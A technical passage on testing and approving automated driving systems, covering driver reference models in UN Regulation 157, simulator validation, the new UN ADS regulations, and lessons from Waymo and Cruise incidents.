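| Item | Training | Conformance test |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the clause | Public | The same text |
| Formula and oracle | The developer's version | A second team's version, written from the text |
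| Recorded traffic | Some sites and dates | Other sites and dates |
| Scenario values | Any from the range | Drawn after the developer has fixed the software |
| Simulator and surroundings | The developer's choice | At least one that the developer has not used |
| Rules for whole runs | Known to the developer | Also some measures not used as rewards |

The last row is based on a distinction from Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, who use formulas about short events to guide training and separate formulas about complete runs to assess the result. For a driving system, the reward might include the distance to the next car, while the assessment also counts how often the vehicle blocks traffic.

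When the two oracles disagree about a run, people have to find out why. One oracle may contain an error, or the clause may be ambiguous. The teams should exchange formulas only after the test, so that neither copies the other's mistakes.

A developer who receives every failed scenario can train on it before retesting, and after several rounds the conformance suite becomes training data. Withholding all details would prevent this but make faults hard to repair. A workable compromise is to release each failed scenario and replace it in the suite with a new one from the same family.

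Repeated attempts make a test easier to pass by luck, even when every scenario is new. Suppose a system that fails in 1% of cases must complete 300 runs without a failure. It has about a 5% chance of passing, which is acceptable for a single attempt. If the developer submits 20 versions that are no better, each with its own 300 runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each version would have to complete about 600 runs. The authority therefore needs to know how many versions the developer has tried, including those that failed.

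## Track tests, human drivers and the validation of simulators

Most of the verdicts described so far come from simulators, and many depend on a threshold that separates collisions a vehicle must avoid from those it may be unable to avoid. A vehicle that drives poorly can pass if the threshold is badly chosen or the simulator is inaccurate. Researchers check thresholds against human drivers and simulators against physical tests.

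### The two driver models in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car controls its own speed and steering at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision is preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it, and the regulation offers two reference models of such a driver. An engineer simulates the situation with one of these models in place of the automated system, and if the model driver crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable. The drafters still expect automated vehicles to avoid some of these collisions.

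Both models cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. They can brake but not steer. The first is known as the competent and careful driver model (CCDM). The second is the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), for which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre publishes the software. They treat a cut-in as follows:

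| | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of danger | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | The vehicles' paths will cross and the gap is below a safe distance |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk and 0.75 s to act | 0.75 s |
| Further condition | Time to collision (TTC) under 2 s | None |
| Deceleration | 7.6 m/s² | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² in an emergency |

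To predict whether the paths will cross, the FSM checks whether

s/u < (d + L₁ + L₂)/v + 0.1

Here s is the sideways distance between the vehicles, u is the other car's sideways speed, d is the gap, L₁ and L₂ are the vehicles' lengths, and v is the closing speed. The left side is the time until the other car reaches the automated vehicle's path. The right side is the time the automated vehicle needs to get completely past the other car, plus 0.1 seconds.

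If the condition holds, the FSM compares the gap with two safe distances. The precautionary distance allows for the other car braking hard, as the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model does. The emergency distance assumes that the other car keeps its speed, as the EU's cut-in formula does.

"Fuzzy" refers to the graded response. If the automated vehicle is travelling at 80 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h, the FSM does not brake at gaps above 74 metres. Its deceleration rises steadily to 4 m/s² as the gap falls to 51 metres. Below 24 metres it brakes harder, reaching 6 m/s² at 19 metres.

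### Where the models disagree

Suppose the slower car is 60 metres ahead in the next lane and drifts towards the automated vehicle's lane at 0.3 m/s. If the cars are 1.6 metres apart sideways and each is 4.5 metres long, the slower car would reach the automated vehicle's path in 5.3 seconds, but the automated vehicle needs 6.2 seconds to get past. The FSM therefore brakes at 2.4 m/s², although the slower car may only be wandering within its lane. The CCDM does not brake, because the TTC is 5.4 seconds.

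A sudden swerve has the opposite effect. The table shows how the CCDM responds to the cut-in from the worked example at three sideways speeds, with a closing speed of 40 km/h.

| Sideways speed | Braking begins after | Other car's intrusion by then | Smallest gap at the 30 cm line that avoids a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.90 s | 0.15 m | 8 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.53 s | 0.73 m | 16 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.34 s | 1.88 m | 20 m |

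In the last case, almost the whole car is in the lane before the model brakes. The EU formula requires a vehicle with belted passengers to avoid a collision from 13 metres at all three sideways speeds. The CCDM's delay is 1.15 seconds however fast the other car moves, so it is stricter than the formula for a slow drift and more lenient for a swerve.

The two models also give different results for the first test case in the worked example, with a sideways speed of 1 m/s and a gap of 14 metres at the 30-centimetre line. The CCDM hits the other car at about 20 km/h, so the collision counts as unpreventable under that model. The FSM starts braking almost 0.8 seconds earlier and avoids it. The regulation says that "guidance can be taken" from the two models but does not specify which prevails. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, warns that developers may treat the models as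 targets and consider any system that outperforms them good enough.

### Comparison with 38 near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared the models with people in real emergencies. The data came from SHRP2, an American project that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in everyday driving over two years. Two rounds of selection narrowed 685 critical cut-ins to 38 near-crashes. In each, the driver had braked, the road was almost straight, and the video was clear enough to reconstruct the other car's path.

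The researchers then removed the driver's response by keeping the car's speed constant from the moment the driver began to slow down until the model braked. The other car followed its recorded path.

| | Human drivers | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human driver | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Began braking before the other car entered the lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

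The CCDM's timing figures cover 34 of the 38 events because it did not brake in the other four, none of which ended in a crash. Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The CCDM crashed in three of those 24 events (13%), though with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32%. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, which is when a fixed delay matters most.

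The human drivers' perfect record is partly a result of how the events were selected, since a near-crash is by definition an event in which the driver avoided a crash. This probably makes little difference, because only three of the original 685 events were crashes. The timing comparison is also weakened because Olleja and colleagues counted a driver as reacting once the car slowed at 0.2 m/s², which can happen when someone just lifts a foot off the accelerator. Part of the CCDM's half-second delay may therefore be the time people take to move from the accelerator to the brake.

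The drivers were also an imperfect sample of competent and careful people. Two thirds were under 35, compared with about a third of American licence holders, and the researchers believe they were average or somewhat less safe. A careful driver should therefore react earlier than they did, which makes the CCDM's delay harder to defend. It also means some of the FSM's early braking may be appropriate caution. But in five events the FSM braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

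Olleja and colleagues conclude that the CCDM is neither competent nor careful, and that the FSM may be too careful. Using the CCDM as the standard could therefore excuse an automated vehicle for a crash that ordinary drivers avoid, while using the FSM could be unfairly strict. Suppose a car drifts slightly, straightens up and then swerves in two seconds later. A model that brakes at the first drift has already dropped back by the time of the swerve, so the collision counts as preventable even if a careful person could not have avoided it.

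### The case for the Fuzzy Safety Model

The FSM's developers had tested it on real traffic before it entered the regulation. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) compared four models and found the FSM most suitable for separating preventable from unpreventable situations. However, they used the highD motorway recordings, which contain few emergencies. According to Olleja and colleagues, the FSM often reacted in these recordings to cars that never crossed the lane marking.

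Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of the developers, later ran a test campaign with cut-ins to find out whether the FSM could also rank preventable cases by difficulty, so that an authority could cover a wide range of conditions with a few tests. They found that the tests were feasible and the model ranked the cases effectively.

This does not answer the objection from the near-crash study. A model that always brakes 0.7 seconds too early could rank every case correctly and still put the boundary between preventable and unpreventable cases in the wrong place. To test that boundary, researchers would have to compare the model's responses with those of careful drivers in the same cut-ins.

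Some of the necessary data may come from test tracks. Digital Mobility Lab's *A critical cut-in unfolds on the CTAG test track* (2025) shows an experiment in Spain that recorded timing, spacing and responses in dangerous lane changes. The experiment is part of i4Driving, an EU project that has developed a library of human driving models as a baseline for assessing automated vehicles, according to CORDIS's *A model library of driving behaviours*. On a track, researchers can measure precisely and control the other car, but participants who expect something to happen may react faster than they would on an ordinary journey.

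Olleja suggests that better models should include urgency and surprise. Urgency could depend on the other car's sideways speed, which the CCDM ignores. NIEON, a model from researchers at Waymo, uses surprise: the driver starts to respond when events depart from what they expected. Including surprise could prevent a model from braking for ordinary wandering, but someone has to specify what a careful driver expects in each situation.

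### What a manufacturer must show about its simulator

A simulator without realistic sensor models can be accurate enough for testing braking but useless for testing detection. The European Commission therefore requires manufacturers to define what they will use a simulator for and to justify the level of accuracy they need. Part 4 of Annex III to Regulation 2022/1426 covers this in detail. For the cut-in test, the main steps might look like this:

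1. **State the scope.** The manufacturer might use the simulator only for dry, straight roads and closing speeds of 10 to 60 km/h. It lists its assumptions, such as constant tyre friction, and explains how they limit the results.

2. **Check the calculations.** An engineer can halve the simulator's time step and repeat the run. If the smallest gap changes noticeably, the original step was too long.

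3. **Find the parameters that matter most.** At a closing speed of 40 km/h, another 0.1 seconds of delay before braking costs 1.1 metres, while a 5% drop in maximum deceleration costs about 0.5 metres. The engineer therefore has to measure the delay especially carefully.

4. **Validate the parts and the whole.** The engineer can compare the simulated brakes with measurements from the real car, and the simulated radar with recordings from the real sensor. Further comparisons can cover the combined system, because parts that work well separately may interact badly.

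5. **Estimate the uncertainty.** Some variation comes from chance, such as small differences in brake temperature between runs. Other uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as an unmeasured sensor delay, and better measurements can reduce it. The manufacturer calculates how both affect the result and adds a safety margin where necessary.

Someone who does not know a simulator's limits can misread a correct result, so the manufacturer also has to document why it trusts the competence of the people who validate the simulator and those who use it. All this evidence goes into a "simulation handbook".

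The regulation does not specify a maximum error. The manufacturer chooses the measures and thresholds, and the approval authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests. This flexibility is sensible, since an error of 20 centimetres matters more in a car park than on a motorway. But a manufacturer that sees the results first could pick a threshold that its simulator already meets, so it would be better to record the threshold beforehand.

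### Comparing matched runs

Comparing the simulator's average with the track's can hide errors, so it is better to compare each track run with its own simulation. Because a robot-driven car never repeats a cut-in exactly, the engineer measures the actual speeds and positions in each run and enters them into the simulator. Any remaining difference between the two results comes from the simulator, the measurements or chance.

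Suppose an engineer does this for five runs of the cut-in with a planned gap of 14 metres:

| Run | Smallest gap, simulator | Smallest gap, track | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 m | 1.9 m | −0.5 m |
| 2 | 2.1 m | 1.8 m | −0.3 m |
| 3 | 2.7 m | 2.3 m | −0.4 m |
| 4 | 2.5 m | 1.7 m | −0.8 m |
| 5 | 2.3 m | 1.8 m | −0.5 m |

All ten runs pass, but the simulator overestimates the gap by half a metre on average. If the differences follow a normal distribution, there is a 95% chance that the next real gap will be no more than about 0.9 metres smaller than the simulated one. In similar situations, a simulated gap of less than 0.9 metres is therefore weak evidence that the real car would avoid a collision.

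The engineer still has to find the cause. The real car might begin braking 0.045 seconds later than the simulated one, or it might brake at about 5.7 m/s² instead of 6. Either would explain the missing half metre at a closing speed of 40 km/h. But at 60 km/h, the late start would make a difference of 0.75 metres and the weaker braking about 1.1 metres. Correcting the wrong parameter would make the simulator match these five runs but leave it inaccurate at other speeds.

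Engineers also need to know how much track results vary when the same test is repeated. Srikanthan, Serbouh and colleagues included repeatability tests in a French campaign in early 2023, along with tests on closed roads. Using more than one site may also reveal errors caused by a particular surface or measuring system. Zenzic's *Consumer Safety Confidence Framework* (2022), a British project on automated lane keeping, combined virtual testing with physical tests at two sites.

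A measured gap between simulator and track applies only to the vehicle, software and situations in the comparison. For example, a half-metre gap in one car's braking cannot be used to judge how well another simulator reproduces radar reflections.

Even a physically accurate simulator can give misleading results if its traffic is unrealistic. In an earlier study summarised in the thesis, Olleja and other researchers created artificial crashes from highD recordings and SHRP2 near-crashes by replacing the driver with one who never reacted. They compared these with real crashes from a German accident database. In the real crashes, the speed differences between vehicles were much larger, and in more than half the crashes the car ahead had not been braking.

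A simulated emergency braking system avoided a substantially larger share of the artificial crashes created from highD than of the real ones, so a test that relied on the artificial crashes would have overestimated the system's benefit. Matched track runs would not have revealed this error, because it came from the choice of situations rather than how the cars were simulated.

### Few runs, soft targets and safe speeds

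Track tests use the real vehicle, sensors and brakes, but they are slow. If each run took 15 minutes including the reset, the worked example's 1,080 cut-ins would take 270 hours, or almost 34 eight-hour days, to test a single clause. In practice, a team might manage 30 runs. If all 30 succeeded and were a random sample of cut-ins, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 10%.

*Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations* (Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues, 2024) reports a driver-assistance test campaign that lasted eight months, even though it covered only a subset of critical situations. *Methodology of highly automated and autonomous road vehicle testing* (Tóth, 2025) presents a method intended to make better use of limited track time. It describes the vehicle and each of more than 1,000 existing test variations with 22 features,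 selects the variations whose features best match the vehicle's, and removes near-duplicates. This avoids the need to design new tests, but the existing ones come mainly from driver-assistance testing, so they may miss problems that arise only when nobody is supervising the vehicle.

Testers also cannot use real pedestrians or risk serious collisions. The United Nations allows them to use driverless robotic vehicles and soft targets, which are dummies that resemble people or vehicles to the sensors. The targets must match the real thing in the features that the system's sensors detect. A dummy that reflects radar like a person may still look unusual to a camera with a neural network, so a target that suits one vehicle may not suit another.

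Safety also limits which situations testers can stage, so the most dangerous cases tend to have the least evidence from physical tests. Under UN Regulation 157, tests must not endanger staff, and testers must avoid significant damage to the vehicle if they can validate its behaviour in another way. Tests of motorcycle cut-ins are compulsory only if suitable standard targets exist. For unavoidable collisions, the manufacturer may use documents to show that the system does not unreasonably switch its strategy.

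Other conditions make the track unlike the road. The surface needs enough grip for the expected result, and the vehicle carries one agreed load throughout the tests. The manufacturer has to cover other loads in documents. Engineers may have to change the map data so that the system will switch on at the track, and they then have to show that the change doesn't affect the results.

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing avoids some of these problems by combining a real car with a virtual environment. The car drives on an empty track while software simulates other traffic, such as a car cutting in. The tyres and brakes are real, and hitting the virtual car causes no damage. But any sensors that the software bypasses or feeds with artificial signals remain untested.

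Authorities currently accept virtual methods in approval tests only to a limited extent. Tóth proposes a way to use results from a related method, Scenario-in-the-Loop, in these tests. UN Regulation 157 allows simulation as additional evidence, particularly for situations that are hard to create physically, but not as a replacement for its track and road tests. A practical approach is to search for a vehicle's limits in the simulator, then use the scarce track runs near those limits, where a small simulator error could change whether the vehicle passes.

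## Approval practice and what deployed vehicles show

In most countries, an authority decides whether the evidence from track tests and validated simulators justifies allowing a vehicle on public roads. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules on what authorities should examine in an automated driving system (ADS). These rules rely less on fixed tests than the EU's cut-in clause does.

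### Two UN rules with shared requirements

The forum adopted two versions because its member countries belong to different treaties.

| | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| Effect | Each country decides how to put it into national law | Authorities grant approvals that other member countries recognise |
| Status in early December 2026 | Established on 24 June | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |

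Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, voted for the Global Technical Regulation (GTR), while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. However, countries have six months to object to the UN Regulation, and objections from more than a fifth of them could block it, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026).

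Both versions require a safety management system, which is the set of company processes for finding and reducing risks throughout a vehicle's life. Auditors check these processes. They might ask who can stop a software release after a failed test.

The manufacturer also has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. It consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For the car in the worked example, one claim might be that it avoids every cut-in collision the EU formula requires it to avoid. The argument could divide this claim into detecting the other car in time and braking hard enough. The evidence might be 1,080 simulated runs and 30 track runs. Without realistic sensor models, the simulated runs would support only the braking part.

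Evidence can come from virtual, track and road tests, and the manufacturer must show that each test environment is credible. After approval, the manufacturer must report critical occurrences promptly and broader trends periodically. The vehicle must also store data, including images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

The January 2026 draft let each country choose whether to run its own tests, which the rules call confirmatory testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) includes a record of the forum's March session, where Japan's co-chair explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

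### Scenarios without fixed limits

The rules have an annex (Annex 5 in the GTR, Annex 7 in the UN Regulation) on generating scenarios and on behavioural competencies, which are things a vehicle must be able to do in traffic, such as giving way to a pedestrian. One table describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Amendments to another table specified a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition" and a deceleration of 4 m/s². GlobalAutoRegs records that the drafters replaced provisional values in a third table with examples shortly before the vote.

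A tester can use such an entry as a functional scenario but still has to choose the numbers and the oracle. Suppose a deer runs onto the road 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 80 km/h. With the braking values from the EU cut-in clause, the car needs about 47 metres to stop, so it will hit the deer unless it steers around it. The manufacturer then has to argue whether a competent driver would have been going more slowly, for instance at dusk in a forest.

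The definitions also affect which duties apply. An expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users", and some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The group agreed in May 2026 to explore the proposal further. If it adopted the change, every clause that protects other road users could apply to the deer.

The forum is preparing a guidance document with explanations and examples but no new obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum was to consider an informal version in November 2026 and may adopt the document in March 2027.

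Some of the proposed guidance leaves hard questions to the manufacturer, such as how many tests of the fallback response are "sufficient". The European Commission suggested removing references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size and encouraging manufacturers to justify their number of scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A manufacturer could then argue that 30 varied tests are enough, although 30 passes are weak evidence of a low failure rate.

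Another proposal concerns the requirement that an ADS drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes wording that would let manufacturers choose or combine several approaches, without presuming that any one is better. Two manufacturers could then reach opposite conclusions about the same cut-in by using different driver models, as happens with the two models in UN Regulation 157.

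### Safety cases or fixed tests

One reason to rely on a safety case instead of a fixed list of tests is that vehicles vary so much. A shuttle on a fenced site and a driverless lorry on a motorway face different dangers, so any list that suited both would be short or full of irrelevant items. A fixed list also lets developers aim to pass those particular tests. The driving programs that Li and colleagues tested sometimes crashed in an easier case after passing a harder one, so it is risky to generalise from a few official scenarios.

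A safety case can also change with the vehicle. In comments to the US road-safety regulator, the non-profit Consumer Reports (2026) supports requiring a safety case because software updates and new operating areas can invalidate old safety claims. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, whose research group at Warwick contributed evidence to the UN rules, calls the safety case and continuous learning from deployment the rules' key features.

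The argument for fixed tests is that outsiders can repeat them and compare the results. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also says that comparing automated vehicles with a hypothetical human driver is not enough without objective criteria. In its 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles to check whether they detect people and objects as well as a human driver does.

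Carmakers also want objective criteria, partly for other reasons. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), their American trade association, notes that US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective and measurable because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The draft did not specify pass criteria for demonstrating a behavioural competency, or how many scenarios are enough. The Alliance fears an "infinite test space" in which a manufacturer can never know that it has finished testing.

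The two organisations disagree about who should check the result. Consumer Reports wants independent verification, while the Alliance opposes requiring government review before a vehicle goes on sale, arguing that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft proposes. If that is true, it is also a reason to keep some fixed tests, because an official needs far less expertise to see whether a car avoids a collision in a test than to find a gap in a long safety case.

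The Alliance also objects to the draft clause that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions", because sensors have limits and other people behave unpredictably. As part of the UN group's work on the question of cause, SAE proposed guidance that would require a manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any collision involving the ADS during its road tests or during confirmatory tests. If the ADS had contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the cause.

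Fixed tests are most useful as a minimum within the safety case. An authority could require every vehicle that encounters cut-ins to pass cut-in tests above the EU threshold, and draw the exact values after the developer has frozen the software. The manufacturer would still have to justify the vehicle's behaviour everywhere else. A pass would show that the vehicle meets one agreed limit, and a failure would directly contradict the safety case. Without this minimum, an authority that doubts a claim has to design its own test and defend the choice.

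China's delegate said in January 2026 that the national regulation would build on the GTR draft with "additional and more detailed provisions". In June, China's industry ministry announced more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). A Level 3 system drives by itself but can ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 system doesn't need anyone to take over within its operational design domain (ODD).

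The mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, followed in August and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests, and that the standard does not cover automated parking. *China* (2026), a page by the consultancy IGARR, described a version in March that combined a safety case assessment with conformity tests. A manufacturer may therefore be able to reuse in China much of a safety case prepared for another country, but it should expect to need further test results.

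The United States has so far chosen voluntary guidance. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a year-long consultation on topics including safety cases, behavioural competencies and traffic laws that differ between states.

### Three failures in service

Driverless cars have carried passengers in American cities without passing a federal test of how they drive. When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it has to file a recall report with NHTSA describing the defect, the events that led to its discovery and the remedy, but it does not have to list the scenarios it tested beforehand. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether the manufacturer missed the situation that exposed the defect, tested it with pass criteria too weak to catch the problem, or tested only easier versions.

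In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta passed a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended while children got off. According to NHTSA's investigation file, the car first stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its side. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway and neither its lights nor its stop sign was visible from the car's position.

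A clause did exist, since every US state forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing to let children on or off. The exceptions for divided roads vary by state. A driver has to stop and then stay stopped until the signals are off. A tester could easily confuse these two requirements, and an oracle that checked only for a stop would have passed the Atlanta car.

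The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars in the autumn of 2025. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. But the district reported further violations after Waymo had told it about software changes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. The repeated violations suggest that the first changes did not cover enough variants of the situation, though a fault in another part of the system could also explain them.

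Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had a more serious failure in San Francisco in October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The Cruise car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over to reduce risk. This manoeuvre dragged her about six metres and caused part of the harm.

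California law required drivers to stop immediately after a collision that injured someone, so a relevant clause existed in this case too. But pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a minor collision. A test suite that checked only whether the car cleared the lane would have passed the wrong response when a person was under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep the car stopped after more kinds of collision.

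The January 2026 draft of the UN rules required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent". The Alliance objects that the agent may take a long time to arrive. A tester would also have to decide what should happen if the car stops on a railway crossing.

In Phoenix in December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, angled across a turning lane and a traffic lane. In its recall report, Waymo attributed the collisions to its software wrongly predicting how the towed vehicle would move. A general duty to avoid collisions applied, but drafters could hardly be expected to include a specific clause on improperly towed pickups. Waymo updated the cars' software within about a month and recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024.

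A metamorphic test might have found this fault even if no one had thought of tow trucks. The tester would make a simulated vehicle follow the same path while facing the other way, then check whether the ADS still predicted that path.

### From an incident to a scenario

An exact replay of an incident shows whether new software handles that one case. To cover the clause as well, developers have to vary the case. For the Atlanta school bus, the work might go as follows:

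1. Reconstruct the positions, speeds and signals from the car's recordings and any outside video. The camera images matter because the reconstruction has to include what the car could see.

2. Run the old software in the reconstructed scenario. If it stops and waits for the bus, the simulation has left out something that caused the violation.

3. Find the clause and formalise it. In signal temporal logic, a simple version is "the car does not pass the bus until the signals are off". Each run has to continue until the bus turns its signals off, because "until" requires that moment to arrive and a car that waited correctly would otherwise fail.

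4. Replace the values with ranges, as in the table below.

5. Add contrasting cases, such as a parked bus with no signals on, so that the software does not learn to stop behind every bus.

6. Test the new software on the incident and the variants. Developers should keep some variants out of training, and add the rest to the suite they run before every release.

| Parameter | Range in this example |
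|---|---|
| Approach | From behind, oncoming, or from a side road or driveway |
| View of the signals | Clear, partly blocked, or blocked until the car is beside the bus |
| Signals | Flashing red, flashing amber or off |
| Duration of the stop | 10–90 seconds |
| Children | None visible, crossing, or hidden by the bus |
| Road | With or without a physical divider |

The ranges for approach and view matter most because Waymo's explanation depended on them. A suite in which the car always came from directly behind would not have tested that explanation. The oracle must also include each state's legal exceptions, since some oncoming cars on divided roads are allowed to keep driving.

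Whether other manufacturers learn from an incident depends on how much of this material they receive. A UN workshop in September 2025 identified in-service reports and accident investigations as one of two main topics for future work on scenarios. The other was differences between countries, such as their traffic rules. Countries had first discussed a shared database, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Scenario-based assessments* records that by November they were planning a tool for sharing information that helps people create scenarios. According to a summary, the work excludes a scenario catalogue and official regulatory scenarios.

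This leaves each company to convert the same report into test scenarios on its own. One might vary the angle of approach, and another only the car's speed. A shared description of the incident would be enough to reveal such differences, even if the UN published no official test.

### Incident counts and exposure

Incident reports don't show how often a system fails unless they also record how often it could have failed. Consumer Reports asks regulators to collect data on the miles vehicles drive with the automated driving system engaged, because crash counts alone aren't enough to judge safety. For a particular clause of a standard, an even better measure than miles is the number of times the vehicle encountered the situation the clause covers.

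Suppose one company's cars illegally pass 20 school buses in 50,000 encounters, and another's pass two in 1,000. The first company has ten times as many violations, but its rate is 0.04%, compared with 0.2% for the second. Two events are too few for a precise estimate, so the second company's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%. Miles would be a poor substitute for encounters, since a million motorway miles at night would include hardly any school buses.

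Small counts also make it hard to judge whether a repair worked. Suppose a fleet has five violations in the month before a software update and one in the month after. If the number of encounters stayed the same and the update had no effect, a split at least this favourable would still occur by chance about 11% of the time. If the second month included a school holiday, the drop would be even weaker evidence that the update worked.

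The number of reported violations also depends on detection. Austin's school buses had cameras that recorded vehicles passing them. A district without cameras might report no violations even if cars there behaved the same way. Comparisons with human drivers have a similar problem, because people often don't report minor collisions, while a company may have to report every one above a legal threshold.

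The threshold is a compromise. The Alliance criticised the draft UN criteria because "medical attention" could include buying a bandage, and a car might need towing only because a minor impact had damaged a sensor. But thresholds based only on injuries and towing would miss a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to include whether the vehicle was outside its ODD, whether a system had failed and whether a remote assistant was involved. These details would help engineers use the reports to reconstruct scenarios as well as to count events.

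Changes to the reporting rules can also create false trends. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew its crash-reporting programme with streamlined requirements. If fewer kinds of crash have to be reported, the number of reports can fall even if the vehicles drive no better.

Incidents in one fleet are not always independent. The two Phoenix collisions came from one software fault and one badly towed pickup. Thousands of cars with the same software can make the same mistake in the same situation, and one correct update can remove the fault from all of them. An analyst should therefore count distinct faults as well as collisions.

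Even a large fleet gives little information about the rarest failures. Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company would have needed about 30 million miles without such a collision to show that its repair had reduced the rate to less than one in 10 million miles. It could test the response in simulation within days if the simulator accurately represented a person under the car.

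### Practice in defence and shipping

Vague clauses are a more serious problem for military testers, because missions change and an opponent may try to confuse the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is advisory, describes American requirements for autonomous behaviour as often "too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable".

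The guidebook recommends assurance cases, which resemble the safety cases in the UN rules, but it is mainly for independent government test teams. A military customer can therefore question a developer's argument and run its own tests. Live tests use real people and equipment, virtual tests have real people operate simulated equipment, and constructive tests simulate both. Testers may combine these types, for example by sending a real robot through a course while software simulates the other vehicles in its convoy.

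Two of the recommended methods deal with behaviour that tests have not covered. Runtime assurance uses a monitor that intervenes when the system approaches a limit, so the monitor also needs testing. Task-based certification approves a system for particular jobs. For example, a supply robot might be allowed to drive on roads in daylight but have to pass further tests before crossing open ground at night. This limits what each set of results has to prove, much as an ODD does for a car.

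Rules for autonomous ships are at an earlier stage. In 2025 the Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026, learn from its use, and bring a mandatory code into force on 1 January 2032. The draft code is goal-based, meaning that it states a goal, the functions a ship needs to achieve it and the performance expected of those functions, but leaves the technical solution to the designer.

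As with the UN vehicle rules, someone still has to turn the expected performance into test runs with specific numerical values. The draft uses "operational envelope" for the conditions in which the ship can operate and "fallback states" for when it no longer can. The collision regulations that Krasowski and Althoff formalised still apply, so testers have a starting point for encounters between ships.

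Fallback is harder to specify at sea than on a road. A ship that loses contact with its remote operators in open water might safely hold its position. In a narrow strait with a strong current, stopping the engine could let it drift into other traffic, and anchoring may be impossible in deep water. A tester therefore has to agree on a fallback for each part of the voyage, then cut the communication link during each part and check whether the ship can still carry out the agreed fallback.
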